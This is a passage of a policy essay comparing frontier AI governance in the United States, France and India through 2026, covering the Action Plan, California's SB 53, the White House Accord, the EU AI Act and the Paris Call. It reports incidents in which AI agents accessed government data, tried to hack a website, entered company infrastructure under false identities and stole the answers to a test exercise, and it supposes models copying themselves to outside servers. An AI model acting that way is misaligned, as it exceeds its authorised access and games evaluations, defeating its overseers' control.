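Five months later the White House turned this view into a programme, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which contains more than ninety recommendations, nearly all for federal agencies. In its introduction, the officials Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio cite the Paris speech and give their objective as "global AI dominance".

The plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, starts with removing red tape and also covers open-weight models, adoption, manufacturing and science. The second, infrastructure, includes faster permits for data centres, a bigger electricity grid and more domestic chip-making. The third, diplomacy and security, combines exports of American AI to partners with tighter controls on the chips that China can buy. The Gulf states have become important customers among those partners.

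America's AI Action Plan includes measures against catastrophe in all three of its pillars. Under diplomacy and security, it says that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in CBRN weapons and explosives. It assigns the testing of frontier models for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, working with developers and with agencies that have weapons expertise. The plan's reason for testing fits the race with China, since it holds that American models lead and that their dangerous capabilities are probably ones adversaries will soon have.

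The biosecurity section is stricter. Someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from an AI model still needs genetic material to build it, and companies sell synthetic DNA to order. The section calls for every institution that receives federal research money to be required to use suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It also calls for enforcement, where earlier policy had relied on suppliers vouching for themselves, and for a way to share data about suspicious buyers. These are real obligations, but they fall on laboratories and DNA suppliers. As in Britain, the government found it easier to regulate the places where a dangerous model might do damage than the company that makes it.

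America's AI Action Plan acknowledges in its innovation pillar that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to deliberate manipulation. The infrastructure pillar adds plans for responding to AI incidents and sharing information about threats to critical systems.

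None of the plan's section headings contains the word "safety". The change of vocabulary had advantages for people worried about catastrophe. By 2025 many Republicans associated "AI safety" with content moderation, diversity policies and European regulation, but few would oppose protecting the country from a biological attack. Security agencies also have the laboratories, cleared staff and access to weapons secrets that a tester needs to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work.

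However, "security" suggests an enemy, and loss of control may not involve one. For example, a system could copy itself onto outside servers because its training went wrong, without anyone using it as a weapon. The White House plan touches on this problem in its passage on interpretability and control, but mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan does not address what a developer should do if it finds that it cannot control a model it has already built.

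The plan also did not require developers to do anything. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025), a law firm's client note, describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals.

### Overriding the states

Federal restraint achieves less if California regulates instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, and in September 2025 the state enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, follow what they publish and report serious incidents to the state. The act counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and its list of causes includes help with CBRN weapons and models that evade their developer's control. According to *Trust but Verify*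 (Ziosi et al., 2026), the choices California makes in carrying out the law will affect AI governance around the world.

The argument for pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Training a separate version of a model for each state is impractical, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, including voters in other states who had no say in it. State governments also know less than federal agencies about foreign threats and weapons.

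Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Action Plan told agencies with discretionary AI funds to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding them, but added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed in late 2025. In December Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband grants. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

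Their recommendations came out in March 2026. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises the main points: Congress should pre-empt state AI laws, so that states could no longer regulate how companies develop AI, and should not create a new regulator. The recommendations again treat frontier risk as a security matter. Under them, Congress would ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. The database lists the framework as proposed, not enacted.

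The framework would have removed California's duties on frontier developers without replacing them with federal ones. That makes it hard to defend as a measure for consistency alone, since a single national rule would resolve the complaint about fifty different state rules.

### The Accord of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the dangers looked less speculative. After the Hugging Face break-in that summer, Nextgov, a news site on federal technology, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the financial markets regulator and had tried to hack an Education Department website. On 29 September Trump met AI executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. "Super Intelligence" here means artificial intelligence in general, because an order of the same day, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the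 older term with the new one in government use.

The company signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). A source told Gold (2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*) that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about a pact at a White House state dinner the week before, and he reportedly drafted the text himself.

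Under the one-page document, each company sets up internal controls on its models, has its own staff check them, hires an independent external auditor, and forms a board committee to review both sets of findings. The controls cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they should also keep models out of systems they were not meant to enter.

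Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" to run the policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December, after officials from the force met the six companies, the White House published the first deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

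The companies' controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This phrase in the statement would have been surprising in Paris. Alignment is how far a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. The controls are meant to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so the White House now names a form of loss of control that needs no human attacker.

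The value of the audits is hard to judge. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that someone else wrote. Under the Accord, the standards are internal, and the deadline for the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. There is no deadline yet for finishing an audit. If an auditor reported that a company's agents had twice reached outside servers and that its controls had missed both cases, the board committee could delay the next model until engineers fixed the problem. It could also go ahead with the release, and nothing in the Accord would let an official stop it.

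### What is binding, and what Congress could change

| Measure | What it asks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Agencies test models, fund research and tighten DNA screening | Binds outsiders only where agencies turn it into rules or grant conditions |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Binding, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
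| Legislative recommendations, March 2026 | Congress overrides state AI laws and creates no new regulator | None unless Congress acts |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI show CAISI new models before release | Voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies adopt controls, audits and board review | Voluntary |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it could gain some legal weight indirectly. For example, a company that copied its new controls into the safety framework that California requires it to publish could be penalized for ignoring them. The Accord also leaves room for Congress or regulators to make the same steps compulsory later.

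The November 2026 elections made that more likely. The day before the vote, Lorica (2026) wrote in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that proposals to regulate frontier developers could be considered more seriously if Democrats won at least one chamber of Congress. They won both, and will control the agenda from January 2027. They can call executives to testify and can refuse a vote on any bill that overrides state laws without offering something in return. They cannot easily legislate alone, because most bills need sixty votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. One plausible bargain would give the companies a single national law and give supporters of regulation a binding version of the Accord.

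The harder problem may be deciding what the rules should require. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, asks whether that would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. He finds it more practical to make companies evaluate an internal model before they use it to build the next one, but wants to know who would decide that the model had passed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, would divide that job between federal agencies and independent examiners. Science, defence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as they already grade nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards for each level.

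### Reversal or continuity

One argument for calling the Accord a reversal is the change in language. In 2025 the vice president dismissed hand-wringing about safety, and in 2026 the White House set companies a deadline for teams to "monitor model safety". The government also accepted that developers need outside checks. On the day of the signing, Huang sat beside Trump and said "Safety is how trust is earned", a statement a British minister could also have made. That autumn Trump also discussed AI guardrails with China's president, Xi Jinping.

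There is more evidence for continuity. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the Accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology. The two sides also read the document differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

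The administration's position abroad hardly changed. In February 2026 the White House's account of the India AI Impact Summit, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), described rejecting global governance as a step towards "real AI sovereignty". Later that year all G20 members endorsed nonbinding, US-backed principles that favour sector-specific rules and advise against new regulators.

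Closer federal scrutiny of models also began before September. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier systems, but the government kept the framework confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. The agreements and the framework look like extensions of the Action Plan's testing programme, made as the models became more dangerous.

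The policy is better read as a continuation of the earlier one, because companies still decide whether to release a model. But the administration now describes the danger differently. In the Action Plan, the main threat was a hostile state or a terrorist using AI. The December statement adds the possibility that an American company's model will do something its developer did not intend. This is a considerable concession from a government that had seen safety mainly as a pretext others used for regulation.

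### How the case has held up

In early 2025, the strongest part of Vance's argument was that the dangers were unproven. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that point, at least for cyberattacks and for agents that leave their test environments. It is still uncertain how likely harm is from biological weapons or the more extreme forms of loss of control.

In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation, and all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei went on to propose principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Vance had told governments to distrust this kind of request from incumbents, although the companies may also be right about the danger. Legislators can limit the harm to start-ups by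 exempting them, as California did by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Self-regulation does not protect against incumbents either, since six of the world's richest companies agreed to the Accord and one of their chief executives reportedly drafted it.

Companies also have reasons to be lenient with themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that policy has to make the laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. A company that delays a model for safety loses customers to one that does not, so even a careful executive has a reason to want rules that bind competitors. Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that it can start within weeks and adapt as the technology changes. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is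 an Innovative Solution*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the White House's voluntary framework a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The strength of the argument about China depends on the proposed rule. The United States could lose its lead during a year-long pause, and supporters of a pause need to address that risk. Reporting a serious incident to the government takes a few hours, and letting CAISI test a model before release might take weeks, some of which would overlap with the developer's own testing. Neither would let a competitor that is months behind take the lead. American leadership would also reduce some risks more than others. It might well lower the risk that a hostile state gains a decisive weapon, but a model that escapes its developer's control is just as dangerous if it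 was built in the United States.

The administration prefers the language of security, which is compatible with binding rules as well as voluntary promises. The United States already imposes binding rules on people who handle nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, and it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China by law. If frontier models belong in the same category, as the Action Plan's own passages on weapons suggest, the government needs a particular reason to rely on voluntary promises from their makers. The reason it has given so far is speed, which is a weak objection to duties that take hours or weeks to fulfil.

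## Dependence as the greater danger: France

France has far less power over frontier developers than the United States, which has mostly declined to use its power. French leaders have concluded that the country's first problem is its reliance on foreign models, chips and data centres, and since 2018 their strategies have mostly tried to reduce it. France's enforceable duties on frontier developers come from the European Union, and in 2023 the French government argued for weaker ones. In the autumn of 2026 President Emmanuel Macron began promoting AI safety internationally, with a UN Security Council meeting in September and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. So far this has changed French diplomacy much more than domestic strategy.

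### The case for building first

A French hospital group that runs its admissions on an American model depends on a company in California, which may retire the model or raise its price, and on officials in Washington, who may restrict exports. In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the US government sanctioned him, although Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. A hospital could not replace its admissions system in a week, so even the possibility of a cut-off gives the company and the US government leverage.

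Dependence also makes a country worse at managing risk. A state that rents a model can examine only what the seller shows it. Even Britain, which has a well-known testing institute, reportedly could not get access to Anthropic's latest model in September 2026.

Rules are also harder to defend when the product has no substitute. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new Llama models from the EU, blaming uncertainty over European rules. If local firms have nothing else to use, each such refusal becomes an argument for relaxing the rule. The regulator can accept losing the American model if there is a decent European one. On this view, a country needs its own AI capacity to regulate at all.

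Some people who worry about catastrophe accept much of this. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted a blueprint for multinational AI development by Yoshua Bengio, several European universities and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group. The blueprint called on countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent to preserve their sovereignty, competitiveness and security.

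But a domestic model protects a country only from a supplier refusing to serve it. It does not stop a foreign model from escaping its developer's control, or an attacker from using one against French hospitals. France built its own nuclear reactors and so trained engineers who understand them, which supports the case for domestic AI capacity. It also gave its nuclear safety authority the power to order a reactor to stop, a power that no French authority has over a frontier model.

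### From Villani to "Osez l'IA"

Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote the report behind France's first AI strategy, published in March 2018. He feared that American and Chinese platforms would capture the value of European data and talent, and proposed that France concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence. Macron promised €1.5 billion by 2022. Villani's chapter on ethics covered opaque algorithms, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. The strategy came out more than four years before ChatGPT and could hardly have planned for frontier models.

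The next major report came from a commission that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up in September 2023, weeks before the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, led it. Its members included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, France's leading developer of general-purpose models, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

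The commission's report of March 2024, *AI: Our Ambition for France*, was reassuring about existential risk. The commission warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism about AI. It proposed a world AI organisation to evaluate and oversee AI systems, which could help a government worried about catastrophe. But none of its twenty-five recommendations would have required developers to show that they could keep their models under control. The commission saw falling behind as the more serious danger, and asked for about €5 billion a year for five years to prevent it.

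In February 2025 an interministerial committee under Prime Minister François Bayrou began the strategy's third phase, a week after the government created INESIA, the French safety institute. The committee identified 35 sites where companies could build data centres quickly. On 9 February, the eve of the Paris AI summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment over the following years. Most of it was private money for data centres, and much of it was foreign, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield.

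These projects had been announced but not completed, and they would make France more independent in some ways but not others. A data centre near Paris is subject to French law, runs mostly on nuclear electricity, and would be harder for a foreign government to shut down than one in Virginia. But its processors will probably still be American, and its tenants may be too.

"Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), the €200 million adoption plan of July 2025, aimed to have every large company, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and half of the very smallest firms using AI by 2030. The government also planned to train 15 million people. Everyday business uses of AI, such as ordering supplies with a chatbot, have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the plan could reasonably ignore it. The problem is that the rest of the strategy also gave it so little attention.

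### What the auditors found

The Cour des comptes, the state audit court, reviewed the strategy's record in November 2025. Its report, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), puts state spending in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, at €1.3 billion and adds that the government tracked it poorly. For 2023 to 2025 the state programmed €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced, and by 30 June 2025 it had used 35% of that. The 2024 commission had recommended spending more than ten times as much per year as the state programmed.

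The auditors still found successes. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, and ranked third for research and training. It had more than 4,000 AI researchers and over 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many start-ups as in 2021. The start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. Only one French company was working on generative models at the beginning of 2023, but about ten more started within months.

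The stated purpose of the second phase was to spread the use of AI, but this went badly. Firms that wanted to adopt AI received very modest support, and adoption did not speed up as expected. The civil service had fallen behind, and schools and universities had not adapted their courses. France did better at producing AI than at using it, even though the programme's economic benefits depend on use.

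No chapter or section heading in the audit names the danger from frontier models. The closest is a section on serving the common good and strengthening trust and security. The auditors also listed five "critical challenges" to put at the centre of policy: training and jobs, business adoption, data, chips and other components, and the use of AI in government. Auditors mainly measure a policy against its own aims, so the omission of frontier risk probably reflects the strategy as much as the audit.

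### The binding rules come from Brussels

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on frontier developers, so France does not need a national law to do so. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The European Commission can change the figure, or designate a model below it as carrying systemic risk, without new legislation, which avoids part of the problem with fixing a threshold in statute.

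The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These requirements began to apply in August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, order the provider to withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

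A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside server. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The code's main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable, though it has to justify the decision to the Commission.

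France had tried to stop the Act from going this far. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, it joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers of the underlying models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models. Mistral was seven months old, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised it and held shares in it. Vance's later argument that safety rules favour incumbents over start-ups applied to Mistral too.

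The French position made sense if dependence was the main danger, because a rule that drove the only plausible European competitor out of business would leave Europe with only foreign companies to regulate. Macron complained after the deal that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent. But the binding duties survived, and Mistral later signed the code, which suggests that it could accept them. Mistral had also announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, including a small investment, which made it harder to defend lighter rules for the company as a matter of European independence.

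The current argument over simplifying the Act mostly concerns another part of it, the rules for "high-risk" uses. France and Germany jointly asked for a one-year delay to these rules in November 2025, and the Commission proposed a longer one in its "digital omnibus" package. According to CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, the deadline moves from August 2026 to December 2027 for AI in sensitive fields such as policing, justice and elections, and to August 2028 for regulated products such as industrial machinery.

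The Commission's reason is that technical standards are late. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also unfinished at the time of a 2026 review of the Act circulated by the Council of the EU. CeSIA objects that Article 41 already allowed the Commission to avoid a delay by issuing provisional specifications, and fears that the precedent will encourage more requests to loosen the law.

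The postponement leaves the duties on frontier models in place, but it does affect one kind of catastrophic risk, because the high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas and water supply. An operator that lets AI control the pressure in a gas network, for example, will have more time to meet the Act's requirements on testing and human oversight.

This division of labour lets France concentrate on capacity while Brussels deals with the developers. Only the Commission enforces the frontier duties, so a French minister who wanted to act against a dangerous model would have to persuade officials in Brussels. But because its market has 450 million people, the EU can set terms that France alone could not, and France can benefit from these rules even though its government resisted them.

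### The turn to safety abroad

The incidents of summer 2026 affected France directly because Hugging Face is a Franco-American company. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot (2026) dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 9–13 July and says that OpenAI's models were stealing the answers to the exercise they were meant to solve. In a second series of incidents, versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's infrastructure and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot calls models that act outside their designers' intentions a real threat and considers it naive to assume that governments know of every case.

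France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and used it to call a meeting on AI on the 23rd. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video.

Two days earlier, France had not joined another initiative, a Finnish declaration that AI must remain under human direction, supervision and control. The leaders of more than twenty countries, including Germany, Spain and Canada, had signed it. They asked for independent evaluations and for safety tests before deployment. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that the French minister for AI had not explained France's absence, and cautioned against treating it as opposition to the principle. Britain, Japan and India had not signed either. With the Security Council meeting so close, France may have preferred to lead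 its own initiative.

### The Paris Call, commitment by commitment

Macron hosted about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, on 9 November. He named three priorities, which Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists as independent public assessments of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text that came out of the meeting. Its main provisions are these:

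| Subject | Who undertakes it | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Policy makers, researchers and developers | Joint methods for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyber and CBRN misuse, growing autonomy, misalignment and loss of control |
| Publication | All signatories | Non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, and a public repository |
| Safety standards | All signatories | "Strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise, plus independent evaluation |
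| Liability | Policy makers | They "recognize the need" for laws to clarify who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Disclosure and testing | Developers | They disclose capabilities, limits and known risks, and support outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Developers | Fail-safe mechanisms to stop model operations "within their control", including in training and internal use |
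| Removal of safeguards | Developers | They "acknowledge" the risk, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open weights |
| Internal governance | Developers | They recognise the importance of monitoring and internal testing, and commit to working on a structure with independent oversight |
| Incidents and alerts | Policy makers, researchers and developers | They commit to information sharing and early warning, and see value in "exploring" a cooperation mechanism |
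| Whistleblowers | Policy makers | Confidential channels and protection from retaliation |

Developers commit to disclosure and to shutdown mechanisms, but only acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, publish open-weight models, and a firm promise on abliteration could have threatened their business.

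The shutdown commitment is probably the most useful because it covers training and internal use, and the summer's incidents began in testing or development. The AI Act applies to models that a provider places on the European market, so it is unclear whether it covers systems that a company keeps for its own research. But the phrase "within their control" excludes some of the worst cases. If an agent copied itself to rented servers in another country, its developer could stop the original but might be unable to reach the copy. The same is true of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

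The Call ties all this to growth. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's own version, opens by describing AI as a driver of economic, scientific and social progress. The Call's stated ambition is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and it presents independent evaluation as a way to build trust and "enable wider adoption of AI". This is the British argument that people will use what they trust, and it fits with a French plan for getting firms to adopt AI. As in Britain, though, "safe adoption" does not cover a developer losing control of a model in the laboratory.

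The list of signatories changed within a day. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's page of 10 November lists nine states and nine companies. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The later list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, without explanation. The later text also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results.

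### CeSIA's objection

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that CeSIA had responded that the Call lacks teeth. The signatories set no shared limits on risk. One such limit might be an agreement to stop training any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen until outside evaluators had confirmed that its safeguards worked. Without a shared limit, if two companies got the same alarming test result, one could pause while the other released its model, and both would have complied with the Call.

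The group's alternative is an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues that such a body could set common red lines and check that companies comply, whereas companies and governments tend to abandon or evade voluntary principles. It concedes that data centres are not nuclear plants and claims only that some inspection methods would carry over.

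France came closest to replying before the Call, when Barrot described the Security Council meeting as the first stage of an international regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible. Early agreements on dangerous technologies are often weak, and a common format for test results would make later limits easier to write. A gradual approach also makes sense if mild terms attract participants who would reject strict ones.

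The mild terms attracted OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, China or the United States, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. France accepted a text that set no limits and still did not get the signatures of the two governments with the most power over frontier developers. This makes CeSIA's criticism strong, even if a stricter text might have had fewer signatures.

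### Diplomacy or domestic strategy

The Call requires little of France that EU law did not already require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had all signed the EU's code, whose reporting deadlines are firmer than anything in the Call. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Liability is the main exception, since the Commission decided in February 2025 to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI. To act on what they signed, French ministers could press for a replacement.

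The French state shows some signs of change. On 14 October, almost four weeks before the Call, Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. The council is where the president and senior ministers decide military and security matters. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, interprets the meeting as putting AI on a level with nuclear weapons and space. On 7 December INESIA published its first results, which Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes as an attempt by a country far behind in making models to gain influence over AI safety.

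Legislation has not kept up. When the defence council met, nearly two years after the deadline for implementing the EU's latest cybersecurity directive, the National Assembly had still not debated the implementing bill in full session. The bill would impose security duties on thousands of organisations. That same month, according to the French government, Iran sabotaged the refrigeration systems of about 700 supermarkets and other shops. The reports do not link the attack to AI, but it shows how exposed ordinary systems already are, before AI makes attacks easier.

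Investment policy kept the same direction after the safety declaration. Three weeks later, on 2 December, the Élysée published a second Paris call, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), on leadership and competitiveness. The next day, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported Macron's appeal to keep up with the United States and China.

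The largest new project is also about capacity. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative, a laboratory that France is founding with Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. It combines public computing power with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit project with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The same article puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

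The new laboratory could show whether the Paris Call has any influence at home. The AI Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, so EFAI might be able to train a very capable model without facing the Act's frontier duties until release. France and its partners control the public computing time and could make it conditional on outside testing and a working shutdown mechanism, which is roughly what the Call asks of OpenAI and Anthropic.

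## Development first: India

While French leaders worry about who supplies their country's AI, Indian leaders have worried more that hundreds of millions of people will get little benefit from it. Since 2018 their strategies have concentrated on using AI in clinics, farms, schools and government offices. The national guidelines of November 2025 name loss of control as a risk but leave most of the response to voluntary measures. During 2026 the government moved towards a law, and on 8 October the IT minister promised a consultation paper within a month, but it had not appeared by 6 December.

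### The case for putting development first

A rural clinic may have an X-ray machine but nobody who can read the images. India has about a quarter of the world's tuberculosis cases, and software that flags signs of the disease on X-rays can help a nurse decide which patients to send to hospital. If a licensing rule delays that software by two years, some patients will die of a disease that has been curable for decades. Those deaths are much easier to predict than a developer losing control of a model. AI could also lower language barriers. Bhashini, a government programme, is building speech translation between Indian languages, which could let a farmer who cannot read describe a crop disease by phone and hear the answer.

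India's parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology sets out the official version of this case in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), which calls AI "a powerful means to overcome traditional developmental constraints". One of its examples is an attendance app in the state of Assam that found 400,000 pupils who existed only on paper, saving money on school meals, uniforms and textbooks. The economic forecasts are less convincing, though the argument for AI in clinics and on farms does not depend on them. The committee repeats an estimate that AI will add $967 billion to the economy by 2035 and describes this as 10% of a $5 trillion target, when it would be 19%.

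The second argument is that most Indian AI work applies existing models rather than developing frontier ones. A small model that advises farmers on irrigation could not plausibly cause mass casualties. Making its developers follow rules designed for OpenAI would raise their costs without reducing risk much.

The third part concerns who writes the rules. RegHorizon's *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), a response to an early draft of the Indian guidelines, raised the concern that standards from the Global North overlook the "distinct and more pressing needs" of the Global South. India has experience with such rules in nuclear policy. It never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the rest promised not to acquire any. After India's nuclear test in 1974, countries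 that supplied nuclear technology formed a group to control its export. This history gives Indian officials some reason to be suspicious when the countries with the best AI laboratories propose limits on AI.

All of this is a good argument against applying frontier rules to everyone, but a much weaker one against rules for frontier developers alone. Requiring a handful of companies to test whether their largest models could help someone make biological weapons would not delay the X-ray software's arrival in the clinic.

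### From "AI for All" to the IndiaAI Mission

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published India's first national AI strategy in June 2018 under the slogan "AI for All". It focused on five fields: health, farming, education, cities and infrastructure, and transport. It also hoped that India would become a "garage" where developers built tools that other developing countries could use. The strategy discussed bias, privacy and security, but, like the French strategy of the same year, it was written too early to plan for frontier models.

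The government came closest to licensing AI models on 1 March 2024, when the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested models to Indian users. Entrepreneurs protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Officials had been worried about unreliable answers, bias and interference in elections, not catastrophe. Still, the episode probably made them more cautious about requiring approval in advance.

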